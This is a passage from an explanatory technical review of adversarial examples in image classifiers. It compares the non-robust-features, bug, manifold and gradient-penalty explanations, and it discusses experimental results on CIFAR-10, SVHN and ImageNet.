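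The reply is fair, but it narrows the features account. If features explain some adversarial examples and accidents explain others, someone has to measure how common each kind is.

### Measuring the mix

Crawford and colleagues attempted this in January 2026. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights. The average of the four networks' output probabilities, $\tilde f$, shows how networks of this type generally see an image. They then scored each adversarial example by how far it moves that average:

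$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

Here $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and ordinary images of the attacker's target class. For example, suppose ordinary cats and dogs are 0.8 apart on average. If an attack makes the victim classify a cat as a dog but moves the other networks' output by only 0.04, the score is 0.05. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' output about as much as replacing the cat with a real dog would. If the score is near 0, the attack barely changes their output, and the example is a bug.

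The test used targeted PGD with 100 steps on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and counted only attacks that changed the label. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, compared with 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. The table also gives results for adversarial training at 8/255 and for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which the next part explains.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Scores below 0.10 | SAM: robust accuracy | Scores below 0.10 | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Scores below 0.10 |
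|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

These are shares of the successful attacks, and weak attacks succeed less often. The ordinary network had 94.1% clean accuracy, so an attack at 1/255 fooled it on roughly 28% of test images. Bugs came to about 18% of all test images at 1/255, 36% at 3/255 and 14% at 5/255. The adversarially trained network's 36.6% at 8/255 is also a share of successful attacks, and few attacks on that network succeed. At 3/255, attacks of any kind fooled it on only about 5% of images, so it must have had far fewer bugs than the ordinary network.

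Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need a smaller change than features do, and that a gradient attack tends to use features once its budget allows them. Bugs are still available at 8/255, because any change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255. PGD moves past the bugs that the weaker attack found because it continues to lower the loss after the label has changed. Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for nearly every image at 8/255. So the 0.2% describes what PGD finds, and an attacker with a different goal would get a different mix.

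The score also depends on Crawford and colleagues' stated assumption that changing a real pattern in the data will affect the other networks and changing anything else will not. This assumption could be wrong in two ways. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure might share a weakness unrelated to the classes, and the score would count it as a feature. Or one network might learn a useful pattern that the other four missed, and the score would count an attack on that pattern as a bug. Crawford and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

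Crawford and colleagues offer two checks. The first is the relabelling test, which fails for Nakkiran-style examples and succeeds for ordinary ones. The second applies the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training, since a network should still recognise a real pattern after such changes. At a budget of 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time after these changes. Nakkiran-style examples kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This is good evidence that the two extremes differ, although Nakkiran's method builds in a pull towards the true class, which may have helped its examples go back. Neither check tests the cut-off of 0.10, which affects how many examples count as bugs. At 1/255, the share of bugs is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 51.4% with one of 0.05. Crawford and colleagues think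 that examples probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

The pattern was similar for a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The share of scores below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

### Flat minima remove bugs but not features

Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training but disturbs the weights instead of the image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|\le r} L(\theta+\nu, x, y)\Big].$$

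The change $\nu$ is the shift of the weights, up to size $r$, that raises the loss most. A network whose loss stays low under this shift is in a flat minimum, where small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2024 that SAM gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy, and suggested that it encourages networks to learn robust features.

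SAM appears instead to have reduced bugs without making the features harder to alter. It cut the share of bugs by more than half at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. To find out whether it had also changed the features, Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest change that would alter them. They modified an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, so that it followed the gradients of the other four networks and stopped when it fooled the one under test. This attack cannot use a bug of the tested network, because it doesn't use that network's gradients. The average change needed was 0.013 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 3 brightness levels, for both the ordinary network and the one trained with SAM. With adversarial training it was 0.051, or about 13 levels. The ℓ2 figures show the same pattern, at 0.38 for the first two networks and 1.61 with adversarial training. On SVHN, too, SAM made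 the features no harder to alter.

So a method can remove many bugs and leave the features as easy to attack as before. This would be expected if bugs and features are separate weaknesses, and it explains why SAM's advantage disappears by 5/255, where PGD mostly uses features. Adversarial training evidently does something that SAM does not, but this is not direct evidence against the gradient account, because SAM flattens the loss with respect to the weights, and the gradient account concerns the loss with respect to the image.

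### Do attacks leave the region where images lie?

A list of 3,072 random pixel values looks like static. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the input space, and each can change in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways while still looking like a photograph. They lie on or near a thin, curved surface that researchers call the image manifold. Training examples constrain a network's outputs on this surface but hardly at all away from it. An attacker might therefore succeed by moving an image off the surface, in a direction along which natural images hardly vary.

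Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how this could happen for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose the data vary a lot along one direction, with variance 1, and very little along another, with variance $v$. The boundary starts at right angles to the first direction, and tilting it by an angle $\theta$ makes the classifier rely partly on the second. If the data are Gaussian, increasing the tilt from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the predicted class of a fraction

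$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan\big(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_2\big) - \arctan\big(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_1\big)\Big]$$

of the data. With $v = 10^{-6}$, a change in tilt from 9° to 81° affects only 0.2% of predictions. Yet the distance from a typical image to the boundary is proportional to $\cos\theta$, so it shrinks by a factor of about 6. The classifier has become much easier to attack, and its test accuracy barely shows it.

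Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. In one experiment, the left half of each image was noise and the right half was either black or white. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, then trained a linear classifier with and without regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every training example. With regularisation, the classifier relied on the right half, and fooling it required a visible change there. Without regularisation, it fitted every noise image by tilting 87° away from the ideal direction, and barely perceptible changes fooled it. Nakkiran's black and white squares show much the same mechanism. When Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from about 4° to 83°, and test accuracy was highest at an intermediate tilt.

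Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting explains adversarial examples in deep networks too. Ilyas and colleagues reject this, because a direction that only fits accidents in the training set would not help a new network classify new photographs. But the two explanations have almost the same geometry, because a linear non-robust feature is also a direction along which images vary little. They differ on whether that small variation predicts the label of a new image. Tanay and Griffin accepted that it can, because some tilting made their classifier of 3s and 7s more accurate as well as easier to attack.

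Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the idea to deep networks. They propose that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, but this steepness also means that a short step off the manifold crosses the boundary. They observed both phases in low-dimensional examples. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated.

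To test whether attacks leave the manifold, they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They split each PGD change into a part along the approximate manifold and a part at right angles to it, then divided the length of the whole change by the length of the part along the manifold. A high ratio means the change points mostly off the manifold. They also ran a version of PGD restricted to the manifold and recorded how much larger its changes had to be.

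| Dataset | Ratio expected for a random direction | Ratio for PGD | Share of PGD's effect from the part along the manifold | Distance needed if PGD stays on the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 8% | 3.6 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% | 6.2 times as far |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.7 times as far |

These figures are weaker evidence that attacks leave the manifold than they first appear. The manifold has so few dimensions that almost any direction points mostly away from it, and CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where PGD's perturbations did so more than a random direction would.

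The last two columns add little independent evidence. Over such short distances the network is almost linear, and an ℓ2 attack roughly follows its gradient. If the ratio is $R$, the part along the manifold should produce $1/R^2$ of the effect, and an attack that stays on the manifold should need to go $R$ times as far. For CIFAR-10 this predicts 3.2% and 5.6 times, close to the measured values. The experiment does establish that these networks are sensitive to directions that the autoencoder does not preserve. A network that used only what the autoencoder preserves would have a ratio near 1.

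The autoencoder is also imprecise. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, while attacks required to leave the manifold moved an image by only about 0.3. An autoencoder achieves high compression by discarding faint detail, such as non-robust features, so a change can leave its manifold and still alter a pattern that occurs in real photographs. Shamir and colleagues associate the off-manifold directions with non-robust features and call the two explanations complementary.

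Evidence from the variance of the data is ambiguous in the same way. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares adversarial changes with the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The top components contribute very little to the changes, and individual components in the middle of the order contribute the most. This fits the off-manifold view, but the study could not establish whether the middle and lower components contain predictive patterns.

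Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found that training against a stronger attack leaves a network's adversarial examples closer to the data manifold. They conjecture that adversarial training prevents the decision boundary from tilting along low-variance directions. A network that had learned to ignore faint patterns would probably behave the same way.

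The relabelled-image experiment and transfer are harder to explain by geometry alone. Shamir and colleagues do offer a geometric explanation of the fixed-target result. Suppose the first network's boundary runs just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. An attack pushes the cats down through the boundary and the guacamoles up. If the second network's boundary stays close to these displaced images, it will run just above the displaced cats and just below the displaced guacamoles. That is roughly where the first boundary was, so the original cats and guacamoles end up on the correct sides. But a flat boundary halfway between the two displaced groups would fit the new training set just as well, and every natural image would lie on it, so the network would classify them no better than chance. The explanation therefore depends on the second boundary staying close to the displaced images.

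Transfer raises a similar difficulty. If natural images contain no class information at right angles to the manifold, the data don't determine which side of it a network should label "cat", and two networks could easily differ. Yet in Nakkiran's tests, a second network trained from different starting weights gave the attacker's label for 52.1% of ordinary ℓ∞ examples and 82.5% of ℓ2 ones. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model, and hope that the shared shape of the manifold will help explain it.

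## Do non-robust features belong to the data or to the learner?

Non-robust features belong to the data in the sense that a faint pattern can predict the labels in a set of photographs whether or not any network uses it. But which patterns a network learns also depends on its architecture and training, and two learners could turn the same pattern into functions of very different robustness. If the data alone were responsible for a network's lack of robustness, removing the non-robust features from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network.

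### Rebuilding the training images

Nobody can list the fragile patterns in a photograph and delete them. Ilyas and colleagues instead rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image from the features of an adversarially trained network. The last step of a deep classifier is linear, and the numbers that enter it, called the representation, are the features the network uses to decide. Let $g(x)$ be the representation of image $x$ in the adversarially trained network. For each training photograph $x$, they took another training photograph $x_0$ at random and altered it by gradient descent to minimise

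$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

where $x_r$ is the altered image. The search took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with no limit on the total change. The new "robustified" training set pairs each $x_r$ with the label of $x$.

For example, the search might start from a photograph of a ship and aim for the representation of a frog. A robust network's representation is hard to change without changing what a person sees, so the result looks something like a frog. The remaining ship features cannot help a new network predict "frog", because the starting photographs are unrelated to the labels. The method assumes that matching the representation does not change any other features.

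As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's representation. Faint changes are enough to alter that representation, so the control images still look mostly like their starting photographs. The researchers then trained a new network on each set of images in the ordinary way and tested it on the usual test photographs.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
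|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. The control shows that the rebuilding procedure does not produce this gain by itself. Gradient masking is also an unlikely cause, since longer attacks of up to 2,500 PGD steps and attacks with a different loss lowered the accuracy by at most 2%. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the old network's weights.

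Yet the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one whose features it was supposed to learn. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues measured robust accuracy at the budget of 0.25 and got 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on robustified versions of the test images and 48.27% on the ordinary test images. Accuracy therefore falls by about 15 points from training to test images, and by another 14 from robustified to ordinary ones. They did not publish this breakdown for the budget of 0.5, where the shortfall is larger.

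### Why so much robustness disappears

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Original, adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Robustified, ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Control, ordinary | 81.5% | 3.4% | – | 2.0% |

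The network trained on robustified images has half the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one at 3/255, and is no better than the control at 8/255. These budgets are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the larger 2019 budget.

Researchers disagree about what robustified images lack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that the data are only one source of vulnerability and that the model needs its own defence, such as adversarial training. With standard training on robustified images, they measured 14.35% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack. They also trained networks on robustified images with three methods that use no labels, the least robust of which gave 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack.

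Tsilivis, Su and Kempe had reached a similar conclusion in *Can We Achieve Robustness from Data Alone?*, first released in 2022. According to Li and colleagues, they found that the 2019 robustified set gave no robustness under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, even with ordinary supervised training. They trained without data augmentation (the random crops and flips used in most training), and Li and colleagues found that augmentation makes a large difference to robustness. The same images can therefore produce networks of quite different robustness, which is hard to explain if robustness depends only on the images.

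Adversarial bugs could explain the gap, since robustified images might lack the fragile patterns while a network trained on them still has weaknesses of its own. Crawford and colleagues tested this using their score, which measures how far an attack moves the output of similarly trained networks. At 3/255, 40.3% of successful attacks on the network trained with robustified images scored below 0.10, the range they associate with bugs. At 8/255, only 9.6% did, although nearly every attack succeeded. So bugs may account for a good part of the failures at small budgets, but they explain few at 8/255.

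Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new network learned non-robust features again, from images that were meant to lack them. To check, they rebuilt the training images a second time, from the new network's representation. To the eye, these images looked much more like the control images than like the first robustified set. The score could still count an accidental pattern introduced by the rebuilding as a feature, because the comparison networks may all have learned that pattern.

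Still, their explanation accounts for more of the evidence than a general appeal to weaknesses in the model. The robustified set determines which label goes with each image, but not how a network must compute that label. The old network might recognise a frog by its outline, and a new one by a faint texture that the rebuilding produced along with the outline. Both would fit the training set, and nothing in ordinary training favours the outline.

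### Fragile patterns inside visible ones

This explanation requires the images rebuilt from a robust network to contain patterns that a non-robust classifier can use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had already found such patterns. They distinguish non-robust features that respond to an artefact of the dataset, unrelated to the visible object, from those that respond to a small part of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts the label well but is easy to alter. They call the second kind entangled with the robust features, because a robust feature would recognise the whole dog, including its nose.

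To tell the two apart, they trained classifiers to rely on non-robust features, using the relabelled adversarial images of the 2019 experiment with either random or fixed targets. They then tested the classifiers on robustified test images, rebuilt from networks trained at various ℓ2 budgets, in which only robust features should be useful. A classifier that had learned only dataset artefacts should do no better than guessing on these images. With fixed targets it should do worse than guessing, because the visible object would lead it to the wrong label.

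| Training set | Original test photographs | Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | Rebuilt, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, nine groups, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, nine groups, fixed targets | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

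The random-target results are well above the 10% and 11% expected from guessing, but robust features that leaked into the training images could explain part of them. The fixed-target results control for that leakage. On CIFAR-10 they are only 1 to 4 points above guessing, and differences between training runs could easily be that large. The ImageNet results are clearer, at about twice the guessing rate, but the groups are unequal in size, so the true baseline is uncertain.

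So at least some fragile features seem to occur together with visible ones. The small patterns may be parts of the visible object, as Springer and colleagues propose, or matching a robust network's representation may also bring in other class patterns. Either reading undermines the assumption that robustified images contain only robust features, and would explain why a new network trained on them becomes easy to attack.

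Springer and colleagues also suggest that robust features are more universal, meaning that different networks are more likely to learn the same ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of images rebuilt from another ordinary network and 79.9% of those rebuilt from a network trained at a budget of 1/16. This comparison is not quite fair, because images rebuilt from an ordinary network keep the look of their starting photographs, which could mislead any classifier. Transfer provides better support, since targeted adversarial examples made with a slightly robust network fooled other architectures far more often than those made with an ordinary one. Apparently there are many fragile patterns that ordinary networks can learn, and they do not all learn the same ones.

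### Learning without labels

If a pattern is part of the data, we might expect a learner with a different objective to find it too. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that train a network without labels. Contrastive learning makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar representations. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image.

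They used robustified images and control-style images rebuilt from an ordinary supervised network, which they treat as containing only non-robust features. After training without labels, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's representation, using the labels of the same rebuilt images, and measured its accuracy on test images. For a method $T$ and a type of feature $g$, let $U(g, T)$ be this accuracy, and let $U(T)$ be the accuracy when the same method learns from natural photographs. The relative usefulness is

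$$RU(g, T) = \frac{U(g, T)}{U(T)},$$

and the overall score is the lowest value across the three methods and ordinary supervised training. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Counting supervised training alone, the 2019 results had been almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823.

Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that it predicts a label. The comparison is imperfect because non-robust features predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

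A simpler explanation for the low score is that self-supervised methods discard much of the non-robust pattern. A control-style image labelled "frog" may look like a ship with a faint frog pattern on it. Contrastive learning rewards a network for representing what survives cropping and recolouring, and masked image modelling rewards it for filling in visible content. In both cases that is mainly the ship, so the linear classifier has to predict "frog" from a representation that may hardly record the faint pattern. The low score therefore doesn't show that the pattern fails to predict the label. The methods do keep some of the pattern, because 0.307 is well above what guessing would score. On CIFAR-10, that is about 0.1 divided by $U(T)$, which is below 0.2 for any method that gets more than half of the test images right.

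The transfer results are more informative because they involve ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 networks, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. All of these networks had learned from the same photographs, so the data alone cannot determine which directions an attacker can exploit. The training objective evidently affects this more than the architecture does.

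### Features without a trained network

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) derived non-robust features mathematically in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. For a very wide network, theorists can calculate the neural tangent kernel from the architecture alone. It describes how a training step on one image changes the output on another. As the width grows, and under suitable conditions, gradient descent on a squared loss approaches the prediction of kernel regression:

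$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,Y.$$

Here $X$ is the set of training images, $Y$ is the list of their labels, and $K(X, X)$ is the table of similarities between every pair of training images. This table has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so the prediction splits into a sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{v_i^\top Y}{\lambda_i}\; K(x, X)\,v_i.$$

Each term turns an image into a number, so it is a feature in the sense used so far. The photographs, their labels and the kernel completely determine it. An attacker can differentiate the formula with respect to $x$ to compute an adversarial example without training a network. Tsilivis and Kempe showed that such examples fool real networks of finite width, provided training barely changes the network's kernel.

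They found that features with large eigenvalues tend to be robust, while some with smaller eigenvalues are useful but fragile. The formula suggests that this is because dividing by a small $\lambda_i$ magnifies any change in $K(x, X)\,v_i$, so a slight change to the image can have a large effect unless the kernel barely responds. Gradient descent also learns the large-eigenvalue features first, because in this model the remaining error in each component shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ over training time $t$. Stopping early would therefore favour robust features.

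This is good evidence that non-robust features can arise without one particular network's random starting weights. They still depend on the architecture as well as the photographs, because the architecture determines the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe found the features surprisingly consistent across architectures, which would help explain transfer. The calculation describes practical networks less well, because their kernels change substantially during training.

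### Is the definition too loose?

Nakkiran called the 2019 definition of non-robust features "vacuous". He pointed out that for every robust feature, some non-robust function gives the same value on every image the data distribution can produce. Every distribution with a robust feature would therefore also have non-robust ones, so the definition could not distinguish fragile data from other data.

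His own black and white squares, whose pixel values all lie within 0.1 of +1 or −1, provide an example. The average pixel value is a robust feature. A second function could equal this average when every pixel is within its usual range, and minus the average otherwise. The two functions agree on every square. But with 3,072 random values, some pixel is almost certain to be within 0.01 of the edge of its range, so an attacker who can change each value by 0.01 can nearly always flip the second function's sign.

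It would be unreasonable to call that function a pattern in the data, but a network trained on the squares could still learn something like it, because the training images alone cannot rule it out. The gap in the robustified experiment may have a similar cause, since training on those images favours any function that agrees with the old network's robust features, including fragile ones. The published reply to Nakkiran discusses his experiments but not this objection.

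*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) made the problem more concrete by studying linear features, which lose $\varepsilon/\sigma$ of their usefulness under an ℓ2 attack. Goh examined the singular vectors of truck and frog images from CIFAR-10, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. None of these directions was both useful and clearly non-robust, but he could construct features that were both by combining directions.

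One construction adds up many fragile directions that are each almost useless. For instance, if 400 uncorrelated directions have equal variance and a usefulness of 0.02 each, their sum has a usefulness of $0.02 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.4$ and is as fragile as the individual directions. This construction is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other construction mixes a useful, robust direction with a useless, fragile one. Suppose the robust direction has a usefulness of 0.4, and the images have a standard deviation of 5 along it but only 0.05 along the useless direction. A mixture with weights of 0.1 on the robust direction and 0.9 on the useless one still has a usefulness of about 0.40, because the images hardly vary along the useless direction. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 lowers this to about −0.50. The mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all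 its usefulness comes from the robust direction.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that such mixtures cannot explain their experiment. With fixed targets, an attack on the mixture would mainly change the useless part, and the robust part would still indicate the original class. A new network would then learn to link the robust part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs, but the network in the experiment reached 43.7% accuracy on them. Goh agreed that the experiment separates the two cases even though the definition does not. The evidence is therefore more convincing than the theory, and a better definition was still an open problem in 2019.

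Other researchers in the same exchange thought the hypothesis was correct but not especially new. Networks that rely on superficial correlations often fail when those correlations change, and an attacker produces the worst possible change. They described networks trained on photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail. These images look plain grey to a person, yet the networks classified 50% of ImageNet test images correctly. They also warned that adversarial training can replace one weakness with another, since it had lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

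Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the filtering result as further evidence that networks use patterns people cannot see. They agreed that robustness should cover more than small changes measured in a norm. But they disputed that the field had already accepted the explanation, arguing that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have.

The choice of norm matters to the definition as well. People choose the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm as a rough substitute for what they can see, and for this reason Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. They illustrate the point with two Gaussian classes that share the same covariance. A classifier divides the difference between the class means in each direction by the variance it has learned for that direction. In a slightly simplified version of the problem with a small ℓ2 budget, adversarial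 training replaces the true variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ tends to grow with the budget. If $1/\lambda = 0.1$, a variance of 25 rises to only 25.2, but a variance of 0.01 rises to 0.137. The classifier keeps nearly all its reliance on the wide direction and cuts its reliance on the narrow one by a factor of about 14. The narrow direction predicts the label as well as it did before, but the attacker's norm has made it costly to use.

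### Can people detect the changes?

If adversarial changes contain real information about a class, human vision might pick up some of it. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*. They altered a photograph in two ways, for example so that networks classified one version of a vase as a cat and the other as a truck. They showed people both versions and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither version looked like a cat, and participants often felt they were guessing, but they chose the "cat" version more often than chance. The bias remained when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

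The bias was small, and people would still have called both pictures vases. A forced choice between two nearly identical images can reveal a sensitivity that never affects ordinary recognition. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the changes mean nothing outside artificial networks. It fits the suggestion that some fragile features are faint parts of patterns that people also use.

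In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that small image changes made with ordinary networks hardly affected which category people reported, but changes of similar size made with adversarially trained networks often did. People therefore seem to share many of the patterns they rely on with robust networks, and far fewer with ordinary ones. This agrees with Li and colleagues' evidence that the learner affects which patterns matter.

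For language models, the question is largely open. The definition of a non-robust feature depends on a measure of which changes are too small to notice, and text has no measure as natural as those for images because it consists of discrete symbols. Adversarial text made for one language model sometimes works on another, as would be expected if both models used the same features. But many language models have similar training data and training methods, and some were built from the same original model, so transfer alone is not enough to distinguish patterns in the data from weaknesses the models share.

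## How does training on adversarial examples act as a penalty on the gradient?

The gradient account starts from a calculation, whereas the features account rests mainly on experiments with relabelled images. The calculation shows that a network trained on small adversarial perturbations must respond less steeply to changes in its input, whichever features it uses.

### Deriving the penalty

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the input gradient at a training image. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

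$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Only the second term depends on the attack. With an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step $\delta_i = \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(g_i)$ makes it as large as possible. This step raises the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, and this sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, $\|g\|_1$. Averaging over the data gives

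$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1\big].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary training loss plus a gradient penalty, and the attacker's budget sets the strength of the penalty.

A different budget leads to a different norm. For any norm that limits the attacker, the dual norm is the largest effect the attacker can get per unit of budget:

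$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\delta.$$

Take an image with only two pixel values, a gradient of $(3, -4)$ and a budget of 0.1.

| Attacker's norm | What it limits | Best change | Rise in loss | Dual norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of all changes | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | ℓ∞: largest entry, 4 |

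An ℓ1 attacker has a limit on the total change across all pixels and does best to put the whole change into the most sensitive one. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel by the maximum amount, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives.

To first order, adversarial training updates the weights as if this penalty were added to the loss, although it never computes the penalty. The training loop finds $\delta$, holds it fixed, and lowers the loss on the attacked image. Changing a weight $\theta_j$ changes the extra term $g\cdot\delta$ at the rate $\varepsilon\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\partial g_i/\partial\theta_j$, which is also the derivative of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. So each update pushes the network towards a smaller input gradient.

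How much a small gradient helps depends on how far the attacker has to push. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, estimate the smallest successful change by dividing the rise in loss needed for a wrong answer by the dual norm of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, turn this estimate into a guarantee. Let $M(x)$ be the lead of the correct class, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other class. No change within the budget can fool the network if

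$$M(x) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x M(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon),$$

where $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes for changes of that size. Dividing all the scores by ten makes the network ten times flatter, but it also divides the lead by ten, so the attacker needs exactly the same change as before. Robustness requires a small gradient relative to the lead, and a function that stays nearly linear within the budget.

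### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the effect of the worst perturbation on the score needs no approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked it out for logistic regression, which computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ and predicts its sign. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the margin $m = y(w\cdot x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The attacker's best change is $\delta = -\varepsilon\, y \operatorname{sign}(w)$, which lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ if we ignore the limits on pixel values. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

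$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\big)\Big).$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the right sign only for $y = +1$.)

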